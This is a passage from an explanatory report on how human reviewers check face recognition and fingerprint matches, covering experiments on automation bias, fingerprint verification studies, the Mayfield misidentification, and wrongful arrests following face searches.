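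Volunteers without labels called 19% of the different-person pairs the same. The figure was 25% when the label was "same" and 17% when it was "different". Counting "not sure" as a rejection, people caught 75% of the wrong "same" labels, while people without labels rejected 81% of the different-person pairs. The "same" labels also made people more likely to accept pairs that did show the same person. People's ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart didn't measurably change, so Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels had moved their threshold for saying "same". If reviewers are already looking at the faces, telling them to pay attention may not help much.

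It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted people's judgment than the computer's. An analyst may therefore be swayed as easily by a colleague's verdict as by the software's.

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 lay people. For some participants, they added a digital mask to one face in each pair. Without masks, people judged 21% of different-person pairs to be the same person when the label was "same" and 16% when it was "different". With masks, the figures were 33% and 13%. By the researchers' measure, masks more than doubled the labels' influence on the threshold. Masks also made people less accurate, but no less confident.

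In a second study, with 497 people, the researchers told those who saw masked faces that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The labels then had less influence than in the first study, though the difference was clear only in the group told 65%. Knowing the figure didn't make people more accurate overall. Like a masked face, a blurred or partial CCTV still gives analysts less to compare, so the software's result may influence them most when they are least able to check it.

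### Supervising software that is usually right

The labels in these experiments were wrong far more often than good software is. Carragher and Hancock studied what people add to a system that is more accurate than they are. In five online experiments, lay adults in the UK judged 84 difficult pairs of faces on their own and then another 84 pairs with a simulated system's verdicts. Half the pairs showed different people. The verdicts came from real software that had judged every pair correctly, and the researchers changed some of them to create errors.

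| Simulated system | System alone | People before help | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Somewhat less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Wrong about pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong about pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Barely better than chance | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

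These results are for people who knew how accurate the system was. The pattern was the same in a further experiment where people didn't know. An accurate system helped people, but on average they never did as well as the system alone. The system in the first row got only 2 of the 84 pairs wrong, while people who saw its verdicts got 14 wrong on average. Even if they accepted both of its errors, they must have overruled about 12 correct verdicts.

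People also often missed the system's errors. In the first experiment, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on different-person pairs and by 5 points on same-person pairs, though only two pairs of each kind had wrong verdicts. Wrong verdicts also lowered accuracy on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people could judge correctly on their own, although Carragher and Hancock had expected people to do better when the system was wrong about these.

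The overall scores weight both kinds of mistake equally. Participants tended to answer "different", so many of their wrongful overrides were probably rejections of true matches, which an agency might accept to reduce wrongful arrests. A check is harder to defend if reviewers pass false positives that they would have caught without the software.

Trust makes this problem difficult to solve, because encouraging reviewers to trust good software may raise their overall accuracy while lowering the share of its errors they catch. Carragher and colleagues gave 160 lay Americans a system that was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, and those who said they trusted the system improved more. But each person saw two wrong verdicts, and the trusting group corrected only 53% of these, compared with 67% for the others. Without the system's verdicts, both groups had judged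 about 78% of such pairs correctly.

Of the 160 participants, 37 beat the system by scoring above 95%, including 15 who got every pair right. Most of the 37 were already good at comparing faces, and high scorers also tended to trust the system more. Each person judged only 40 pairs with help, so some of the 37 were probably lucky. Repeated tests could show who can reliably correct such software, and Carragher and colleagues suggest that agencies might recruit those people.

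Mueller and colleagues used a more realistic mix, in which only 16 of 160 pairs showed different people, and real software that judged all 160 correctly. Londoners judged each pair without help, then saw the software's output and judged the pair again. They knew that the software had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. Nobody scored 100%, although anyone who always agreed with the software would have. Because the software made no errors, the experiment measures how often people overrule correct outputs but not how often they catch wrong ones.

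Its main contribution is a comparison between showing people a similarity score and showing them only a verdict. One group of 54 people saw a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. However, the group without scores became more inclined to answer "match" and so made more mistakes on pairs that showed different people. The group with scores changed their answers less when the score was close to the threshold, where the software's result was least certain.

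That result does not necessarily conflict with the advice to hide scores from analysts. The scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment were random, so any influence they had was harmful. Mueller and colleagues used real scores, which gave people some indication of how far to rely on the software, and showed them only after people had given their own answers. An analyst who records a conclusion before seeing the score could get some of the benefit of both approaches. The benefit may be small, because Carragher and Hancock found no significant improvement from adding a score to the verdict.

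### Showing the advice later, or only on request

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, tested whether the timing of advice could stop people from accepting wrong verdicts. They ran three experiments with lay people in Germany, using software that was correct on about 92.5% of the pairs. In the first, people could ask for the software's verdict, and in the second they could ask for a similarity rating. In the third, they gave their own answer and saw the software's verdict only if it disagreed. The researchers compared each arrangement with advice that appeared alongside the faces from the start.

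None of the three arrangements significantly changed overall accuracy. People followed the software's verdict more often when they had asked for it, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. They followed the software less often when they had asked for a similarity rating, or when its verdict appeared only after they had given a different answer. In both cases, they accepted fewer wrong verdicts but also rejected more correct ones.

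A police unit might welcome this trade-off for "same" verdicts if it worries more about false positives than about lost leads. But the delay seems to have made people more reluctant to take advice in general, without making them much better at recognising wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that no single arrangement suits every use.

### Combining separate judgments

Researchers have had better results when a formula makes the final decision. The person and the software each rate how likely it is that two photographs show the same person, and neither rating depends on the other. The formula then takes a weighted average:

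combined rating = w × person's rating + (1 − w) × software's rating

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the person's rating counts. Researchers call this method fusion. Suppose both ratings run from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person) and count equally. The table shows three pairs of photographs, each showing two different people.

| Pair | Examiner | Software | Average | Result |
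|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −3 | −1 | Different people, correct |
| B | −3 | +1 | −1 | Different people, correct |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 | Same person, wrong |

For pair A, the examiner is slightly wrong and the software is confidently right, so the software's rating decides the result. For pair B, the examiner corrects the software. In both cases the more confident rating outweighs the other, which helps as long as the more confident rating is usually the correct one.

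The best-known evidence comes from Phillips and colleagues' *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), which found that combining human and algorithm judgments could be more accurate than either alone. Kokje and colleagues report that one trained examiner combined with an algorithm reached perfect accuracy in that study. Averaging several people's judgments also helps, and the result can be more accurate than the best individual among them.

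Fusion avoids two problems that arise when people supervise software. The software's output can't shift the examiner's threshold, because the examiner rates the faces before seeing that output or without seeing it at all. The examiner also doesn't have to decide how much weight to give the software, which people do badly. Carragher and Hancock point out that a formula can set the weight from each side's past accuracy. Having people answer before they see the software's output solves only the first problem. The Londoners in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues did that for every pair, and they still overruled correct outputs in their final decisions.

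The comparison between fusion and supervision isn't entirely fair, because Phillips and colleagues' best result came from trained examiners, while the supervision experiments tested lay people. Some of fusion's advantage may come from the examiners' skill. An experiment that tested the same examiners under both methods would show how much.

Fusion may also help less with false positives than its overall accuracy suggests. Barragan and colleagues note that the earlier research didn't report false positives and missed matches separately, and they suspect that people mainly helped by recognising matches the software had missed. A person can often see that a bad photograph or an injury explains a low score. False positives are harder to catch, since people and software tend to find the same faces difficult. But for pairs of different people, Carragher and Hancock found only a weak link between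 the software's scores and human accuracy, so people could still catch some false positives.

A police unit could use fusion without changing its software. The analyst would rate each candidate before seeing any scores, and a formula would combine the two using weights from tests on realistic images. Carragher and Hancock add that the analyst would still need a way to flag a glaring error by the software. The unit would also have to set its weights for candidate lists, because weights based on ordinary pairs could be wrong for them. Every candidate near the top of a list has a high score compared with the rest of the database, so much of the protection against a look-alike depends on the analyst's rating. If the look-alike fools the analyst too, as with pair C, no choice of weights will correct the result.

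## The second examiner: evidence from fingerprint verification

Fingerprint units have long worked the way many face recognition units now do. A computer searches a database, one examiner compares the candidates it returns, and a second examiner checks any match. Researchers have tested hundreds of working examiners on prints whose source was known to the researchers, so they can estimate how often one examiner makes a mistake and how often a second would make the same one.

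### From a crime-scene mark to a verified match

A fingerprint left at a crime scene, which examiners call a latent print or mark, is often smudged, distorted or incomplete. Examiners compare it with known prints, which police or employers have taken with ink or a scanner. They use a four-step method called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification). The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes how the FBI Laboratory applies this method.

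In the analysis, the examiner decides whether the mark has enough reliable detail to be worth comparing. The examiner looks at the overall flow of the ridges, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and sometimes tiny details such as pores. If the mark has too little reliable detail, the examiner records it as having no value and stops.

The automated search comes next if the police have no suspect. The examiner marks some of the features on a digital image, and the software looks for known prints with a similar arrangement. The FBI's system returned the 10 or 20 highest-scoring candidates from a criminal file that covered more than 67 million people by 2011.

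In the comparison, the examiner looks at the mark and a known print side by side. In the evaluation, the examiner decides whether the same finger made both (an identification), different fingers made them (an exclusion), or the result is inconclusive. In the verification, another examiner repeats the work. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) note in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* that professional guidelines required verification only for identifications. Verification therefore guards against false positives, but a wrong exclusion may never be checked.

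### The order of the candidate list

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether a candidate's place on the list affects the examiner's decision. They gave each of 23 qualified examiners 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. The examiners had to judge every candidate and believed they were doing ordinary casework. In total, they received 3,680 lists and made 55,200 comparisons. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last.

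When the true match was on the list, examiners failed to identify it 27% of the time. They missed 26% of the matches in first place, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% in last place, but these differences could be due to chance. However, examiners spent the most time on the first candidate, and they missed more matches when they worked quickly, especially if the match was lower down. The journal article *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) states in its summary that position affected these misses, but the full report shows that the effect depended on how long the examiner took.

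Examiners also made 49 false positives, mostly on candidates in the first two places. Dror and Wertheim thought that 37 of these might be clerical errors, because the examiner had marked more than one candidate on the same list as a match. The remaining 12 also clustered near the top. In some cases the true match was further down the same list, which the researchers took as proof that position had caused the error. But the software puts the closest look-alikes first, so similarity may have caused these errors instead. In a second experiment the researchers shuffled some of the lists, and false positives still clustered near the top. However, there were only 31 of them, and the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

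The database in these experiments held only about 3,000 sets of prints, so it contained far fewer close look-alikes than a national database does. List order probably also matters more in laboratories that let examiners stop as soon as they find a match, because those examiners never see the candidates below it. Shuffling the list would prevent the software's ranking from influencing the examiner.

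### Errors that another examiner would catch

Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones from searches of an FBI database of 58 million people. In 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, examiners made six false positives, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching prints, and 85% of examiners made at least one such error.

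The researchers gave each pair to about 23 examiners, who did not review each other's work, and counted how often two of them made the same error. This shows what a blind second examiner would have caught. No two examiners made the same false positive. On five of the six pairs that drew a false positive, a large majority of examiners correctly excluded the match, and on the sixth most answers were inconclusive. A blind second examiner would therefore very probably have caught all six errors.

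Wrong exclusions were more likely to recur. If they had been spread evenly across matching pairs, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded the same pair about 0.3% of the time. The researchers estimated the real figure at 0.85%. It was higher because some pairs misled many examiners. Of the 18 examiners who compared one pair, 15 wrongly excluded it, apparently because the known print was badly distorted. The calculation in the earlier section on independent checks would therefore overstate the protection a second examiner gives, as it does with look-alike faces.

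Seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged some of the same pairs again without being told they had seen them before. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, estimated that a different examiner would catch 81% of wrong exclusions, while the same examiner caught 70% on a second attempt. Much of the advantage of using a different examiner arose because a few examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors.

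When examiners did not repeat an error, they usually still failed to reach the right answer. Of the 226 wrong exclusions that examiners saw again, they repeated 68 and changed 47 to correct identifications. In the other 111 cases, they called the comparison inconclusive or the mark worthless. A laboratory that gets two different answers still has to decide what to report.

*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) measured the accuracy of 109 examiners before and after verification. The false positive rate was 3.0% when examiners worked alone and 0.0% after verification. The rate of wrong exclusions fell from 7.5% to 2.9%.

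The figures before verification come from 4,536 decisions, and those after it from only 532. Some of the 532 must have involved matching prints, which can't produce a false positive. Even if all 532 had involved non-matching prints, finding no false positives would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The 0.0% therefore shows that false positives became rarer, but not that verification eliminates them.

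Pacheco and colleagues also included inconclusive answers when they calculated the rates. This lowers the error rate, because inconclusive answers count as decisions but not as errors. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects to this method in a study of handwriting examiners, where leaving out the inconclusive answers raised the false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. Including them makes sense for an agency that wants to know how often a comparison ends in a false accusation, but leaving them out is better for judging how far to trust a definite answer.

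Databases have grown since the study by Ulery and colleagues, and larger databases may contain more similar prints from different people. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners on prints from searches of the FBI's newer system. They assigned each examiner 100 pairs of prints, 20 of which matched. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the examiners did not know this proportion.

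Examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching ones. Other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions but none of the wrong identifications, most of which came from one participant. A second examiner is particularly useful against wrong identifications, because almost anyone else would have reached a different conclusion.

Verification can also reject correct matches. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners failed to confirm 5.8% of correct identifications. Such rejections were more common for difficult prints. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, when an examiner rated an identification as difficult, another examiner agreed with it only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for easier ones.

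### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. The FBI wrongly matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, sets out what each reviewer knew when he agreed with the match.

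| Reviewer | What he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, the FBI supervisor who ran the search | The candidate's FBI number and which finger the print came from, but not his name | Compared the prints and declared an identification |
| John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract | That an FBI examiner had already made the identification | Waited for the original inked prints, then verified the match |
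| Michael Wieners, the unit chief | The conclusions of both Green and Massey | Reviewed their results without doing a full examination, and agreed |
| Kenneth Moses, an outside expert whom Mayfield's lawyers selected and the court appointed | That the FBI had identified Mayfield | Examined the prints after Mayfield's arrest, and agreed |

Mayfield was fourth on a list of 20 candidates. Once Green decided that Mayfield's print matched, he stopped comparing the others, as was normal in the unit. Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison, and one may have mentioned his concerns to Green only in passing. Another unit chief did what the laboratory called a peer review, which checked the report's format but not the comparison.

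Spanish police reported on 13 April that their comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI Laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match, though it had not found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. In a sworn statement supporting Mayfield's arrest, an FBI agent called the match a "100% identification" that Wieners and Massey had both verified. A judge who read the statement could reasonably have thought three examiners had each done a full comparison. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for 14 days. He was released after Spanish police identified the print as belonging to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

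The Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes* gives the unusual similarity of the two men's prints as a major reason for the error. As many as ten features were in roughly the same positions, and Moses said he had never seen or read of two different people sharing even eight. The search had made such a coincidence more likely because it covered more than 47 million people and picked out the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. An expert who had investigated 25 to 30 wrongful identifications for a professional certification board told the Inspector General that all but one had come from computer searches.

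Green also let Mayfield's print influence how he read the mark. Before the search, he had marked seven features on the mark. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit that print better. Daoud's print later showed that he had been right the first time about four of those five. Green eventually listed 15 points of agreement, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger.

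How much the verification procedure contributed is less clear. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review, but he was not the official verifier. Massey, who was, declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the procedure, partly because Moses had reached the same conclusion and had no colleagues at the FBI to please. But Moses knew what the FBI had concluded, so his agreement does not show what a blind examiner would have done.

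Verification appears to have been a weak check in that unit. Wieners said that since becoming chief in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Even if the first examiners were very careful, that record is surprising, because examiners in the accuracy studies often disagreed about correct identifications too.

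The accuracy studies found that examiners almost never repeat each other's false positives, but in the Mayfield case three examiners repeated Green's. The studies contained a few hundred non-matching pairs at most, and a resemblance as close as the one between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints is rare enough that they could easily have included none. They are good evidence about individual lapses, which are probably the most common kind of false positive, but much weaker evidence about a look-alike that would mislead almost anyone.

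### Telling the verifier what others concluded

In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) examined how verifiers respond to a colleague's conclusion. They gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen received conclusions attributed to an internationally recognised expert in a real case, with an official report. Another 12 received conclusions attributed to an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 received no conclusions. The researchers also tested 86 medical students under the same three conditions.

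The information influenced the students more than the specialists, though it did make the specialists more reluctant to declare an identification. Specialists who received it made 4 errors in total, compared with 46 by students, but there were more students.

The Miami-Dade study found a similar reluctance. Under biased conditions, second examiners confirmed only 73.0% of correct identifications, compared with 94.2% without the bias. They also repeated 3.5% of the false positives, up from none. In these conditions, bias mainly made examiners reject correct matches, although it also let a few false ones through.

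Both results may understate how readily verifiers agree in real cases. Dror and Wertheim point out that people who know they are in a study may not believe the background information, which weakens its effect. Examiners may also be more cautious when they know someone is testing them. Wieners, by contrast, was doing real work when he deferred to two colleagues he admired.

Research on real firearms cases supports this concern. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study in which the odds that two examiners would disagree were five times higher when the second did not know the first one's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Nobody can be sure who was right in real cases, so the second examiner may have been wrong in some of the extra disagreements. But the result suggests that many verifiers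 who know a colleague's conclusion accept it when they would otherwise have disagreed.

The article calls non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it can give the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. That seems too strong for verification in general, since in the inspection experiments described earlier, pairs could do better than one person even when the second inspector saw the first one's marks. But the criticism fairly describes the sworn statement in the Mayfield case, which presented Wieners's agreement as a verification.

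### Blind verification and linear sequential unmasking

Withholding the first examiner's conclusion and notes doesn't make a verification blind if the laboratory sends the second examiner only identifications, because the second examiner can then guess the conclusion. Ulery and colleagues recommend mixing in exclusions and inconclusive comparisons.

Mixing exclusions with identifications also helps with the tendency to miss errors when they are rare. In the study, 99.8% of identifications were correct, so a verifier who saw only identifications would see about two errors in every thousand. The drawback is the extra work, as one search can produce a long list of exclusions. A laboratory could reduce this work by verifying only a sample of the exclusions, as long as verifiers see enough of them that they can't guess the answer.

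The FBI introduced blind verification after the Mayfield case, but it was still uncommon elsewhere when Ulery and colleagues published their study in 2011. It could have helped in a Texas murder case described in the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint*. Investigators found a palm mark, apparently in blood, near the victim's body. In 2010, a private laboratory compared it with the palm print of Joseph Webster and reported no identification. In 2013, after a DNA search had pointed to Webster and another man, the police asked the laboratory to look again. An examiner obtained a better print from Webster and this time identified him. A jury convicted him in 2016.

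The better print or the DNA result may have changed the answer, and the laboratory's records don't show which. Examiners who later compared the prints blind found the comparison inconclusive, but they worked from poorer images. The Commission's expert saw some correspondence between the mark and Webster's print, and thought examiners might disagree about how much it meant. The Commission concluded that the mark should have been verified blind, because it was difficult to read and important to the case. If an examiner who didn't know the DNA result had compared the mark with the better print in 2013, the court would have had a much clearer idea of what the fingerprint evidence added.

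Blind verification stops one examiner's conclusion from influencing the next, but it does not stop the suspect's print from influencing either of them. Linear sequential unmasking, described earlier for faces, addresses that problem. The examiner records the features of the mark before seeing a known print, sees any relevant case details only after that, and documents any change to the original notes.

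The FBI now requires examiners to complete and document their analysis of a mark before they look at any known print. Under this rule, Green would have had to record what he saw in the Madrid mark before seeing Mayfield's print, and a reviewer could have noticed that he later reinterpreted five of his original seven features and added several more, all in favour of a match. The Inspector General could reconstruct some of these changes only because Green had marked features for the computer search.

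The procedure makes such changes visible, but a reviewer can't tell from it which ones are justified, since a clear known print sometimes helps an examiner understand a smudge. It also couldn't have removed the real similarities between Mayfield's print and Daoud's. Ulery and colleagues showed examiners each mark before the known print, so the study's low false positive rate comes from work done partly in this order. The researchers did not test how many more errors examiners would have made in a different order.

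### How far the results apply to faces

The reassuring results on fingerprint verification depend on a very accurate first check. If fingerprint examiners compare 1,000 non-matching pairs and wrongly identify 0.2% of them, the second examiner has two errors to catch. In one of the face experiments described earlier, untrained volunteers accepted 19% of pairs showing different people as matches, which would send 190 wrong matches out of 1,000 to the second reviewer. If that reviewer had the same error rate and the checks were independent, 36 would survive both. The real number would probably be higher, because the errors of two people comparing the same faces are not fully independent. Trained facial examiners should do better.

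The type of error also matters. Most false positives in the fingerprint studies were individual lapses that other examiners would have caught. False positives in face comparison are more like the wrong exclusions in those studies, or the Mayfield error, because some people look alike.

Fingerprint examiners also often decline to answer, which their low error rates don't show. In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, they judged the mark worthless or the comparison inconclusive for 30% of non-matching pairs. A face unit could lower its false positive rate by letting analysts decline too, although it would lose some correct leads. Analysts need to be able to do so in serious cases. The Inspector General warned that an examiner who fears letting a terrorist go may declare a match in a borderline case, and recommended that the FBI make more use of "inconclusive".

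The fingerprint procedures are easier to transfer to face comparison than the error rates. Before opening the candidate list, a face analyst could record which features of the probe image are clearly visible and which might be shadow or blur. Otherwise, a dark patch on a cheek may start to look like a scar once a candidate with a scar appears. The second analyst could receive the probe image and the whole candidate list in a new order, without learning whom the first analyst chose. If the second analyst picks someone else or nobody, the unit has good reason to hold back the match.

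## From a face match to an arrest: corroboration, supervisor, prosecutor and judge

Once a face recognition unit releases a match, an investigator decides whether the person becomes a suspect. Under most police policies, a match is only a lead, so officers may investigate the person but need other evidence before making an arrest. A spokeswoman for Clearview AI, whose search engine covers billions of photographs, many copied from the internet, likewise told A&E Crime + Investigation that the software "generates leads, it does not make identifications" (*AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months*, 2026).

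This rule lets an analyst release a match without being certain of it, because an investigator is supposed to look for corroboration. But the investigator may assume that a trained analyst has already identified the person, and then nobody verifies the match. The rule can also fail when investigators do look for more evidence, if that evidence rests on the same resemblance.

### What counts as corroboration

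An investigator can judge whether a piece of evidence supports a face match by asking whether it would probably look much the same if the matched person were an innocent look-alike. If so, the evidence adds little.

Photo line-ups often fail this test. An officer shows a witness the suspect's photograph among several of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If police suspect an innocent man because he owns a car like the one used in the crime, he has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so a witness who guesses will usually pick a filler. But a face search produces a suspect because he looks like the culprit. He will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness is likely to pick him even if he is innocent. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, who is suing over his arrest in Florida, argue in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that such an identification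 "merely repeats" the match. The psychologist Gary Wells, who studies eyewitness errors, told the Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025) that police may in effect trick witnesses this way, even without realising it.

Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose police hold 100 line-ups, 50 with a guilty suspect and 50 with an innocent one, and witnesses pick the guilty suspect in 70% of the first group.

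| How police found the suspect | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tip; witnesses pick 5% of innocent suspects | 35 of 50 | 2 or 3 of 50 | 93% |
| Face search; witnesses pick 50% of innocent suspects | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 58% |

The case file contains a witness's positive identification either way, but that identification raises the chance that police have the right person from 50% to 93% after an ordinary tip and only from 50% to 58% after a face search. A line-up can still help after a face search if the witness remembers something the camera missed, and a witness who rejects the suspect gives police a reason to doubt the match.

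A detective who compares the culprit's picture with the suspect's driving licence or social media photographs has the same problem. The detective may sincerely see a likeness, because the two people do look alike. Social media can corroborate a match, but only if the detective looks at something other than the face. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police wanted for bank fraud. Detectives thought she looked like the woman in the bank's pictures. Her location-tagged posts would have shown that she was in Oklahoma at the time.

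| Evidence | What it would probably show for an innocent look-alike |
|---|---|
| Witness's choice from a line-up | Often an identification |
| Detective's comparison of photographs | A strong likeness |
| Height, build or tattoos | Often a difference, since the software compares only faces |
| Fingerprints or DNA from the culprit | No match |
| Phone location, bank records or dated posts | That the person was somewhere else, if the records exist |

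Records like these are often better at clearing a suspect than at incriminating one. If a suspect's phone was in another state at the time of the crime, that is strong evidence of innocence, but if it was near a busy station, so could thousands of other people's phones have been. The lack of an alibi isn't corroboration either. Christopher Gatlin, whom St. Louis police arrested for an assault on a train platform, thought he had been at home that day but couldn't prove it, because police first approached him eight months later.

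Even a correct match may not connect someone to a crime. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after a face search correctly identified him in a bank's video. He had been at the bank that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Another comparison of his face would only have confirmed that he was the man in the video, but checking the time of the fraudulent transaction would have cleared him.

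### Robert Williams and the Detroit rules

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from an expensive shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan had picked him from hundreds of photographs returned by face recognition software. When lawyers questioned her in 2023, she said she had "loved" how well his facial hair, lips and cheeks matched the thief's. Her detailed comparison was wrong, but a photo line-up before the arrest seemed to confirm it.

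The Michigan State Police told the Washington Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. Detroit's police department had no policy on face recognition at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. It later required three people to approve a match before investigators could use it, the department told FOX 2 Detroit (*Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*). But three people who compare the same two faces can make the same mistake. In February 2023, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match and another line-up. That August, the police chief announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, Fortune (2024) reported.

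Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000, without admitting liability. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the new police rules, and the court can enforce the settlement for four years. Police may run a face search only when investigating serious violent crimes or the most serious home invasions. Two examiners and their supervisor must sign off on any match. Before an arrest or a warrant request, two commanding officers must also approve the case in writing. The examiners and their supervisor look mainly at the faces, but the commanding officers can ask what else links the person to the crime.

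Under the rules, a match and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest. A supervisor must also confirm that police have an independent reason to suspect someone before they show that person's photograph to a witness. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, so that the officer can't give hints. The witness could still pick an innocent person who looks like the culprit. The rules ban using an image from the face search in the line-up, but that doesn't prevent this mistake if police can use another photograph of the same person. Most of the protection comes from requiring independent evidence first.

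The rules also require police to attach a report on the match to any warrant request. The report must include the original probe image, list its faults and describe any editing. It must also give the number and dates of the other photographs of the candidate in the database. A reviewer could then apply the test described earlier by checking whether those photographs also ranked high.

The rules are less clear about what counts as independent evidence. They give "eyewitness testimony" as an example, and the form has a box for "Witness Statements". A supervisor could tick that box because an acquaintance thought the picture looked like the suspect. In Maryland, police pressed Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer into wrongly confirming that Sawyer was the man in the pictures. The probation officer later retracted the statement. Indiana has a law similar to Detroit's rule on matches and line-ups.

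### The steps police skipped

Police outside Detroit have also relied on matches without independent evidence. The Washington Post identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records of 17 didn't show whether officers had looked for corroboration. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

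This is 65% of the departments with detailed records, not 65% of their arrests, and a single case could put a department among the 15. Departments that keep good records and agree to share them may also differ from the rest, though it's hard to see why they would be more careless.

The reporters also examined eight wrongful arrests. The table takes one count from Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025) and the rest from Lazzaro (2025), *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*. Both summarise the newspaper's findings.

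| What police did | Cases out of eight |
|---|---|
| Failed to check an alibi | 6 |
| Relied on a problematic witness statement | 6 |
| Failed to collect key evidence | 5 |
| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
| Ignored evidence that contradicted the match | 2 |

In the Gatlin case, the victim had a brain injury from the assault and told police he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective kept asking questions and encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and the victim eventually chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he removed an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024, a judge who watched the video of the line-up ruled that prosecutors couldn't use the identification, and they dropped the charges.

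The victim nearly prevented the error when he discarded the photograph. If police had recorded that first answer as the result, they would have had evidence against the match. Instead, the detective assumed the match was correct and treated the victim as if he needed help to agree with it.

In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. The police had the evidence they needed to catch the error. Rules about collecting corroboration won't help unless someone also has to explain conflicting evidence.

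### The Angela Lipps case, check by check

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. Police in the neighboring city of West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photograph on a fake card through Clearview's face recognition software. It returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

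The woman on the fake card might not have been Lipps. The woman in the bank might also not have been the woman on the card, because the photograph on a fake card may not show the person who uses it. Even a perfect face search would have ruled out only the first error.

West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo police, who had requested it, according to West Fargo's statement to MPR News in *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. West Fargo police didn't seek charges in their own case because they thought they had too little evidence against anyone. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that a search had also covered the banks' surveillance photographs, so they believed the software had linked Lipps to the woman in the bank. It had linked her only to a picture on a card.

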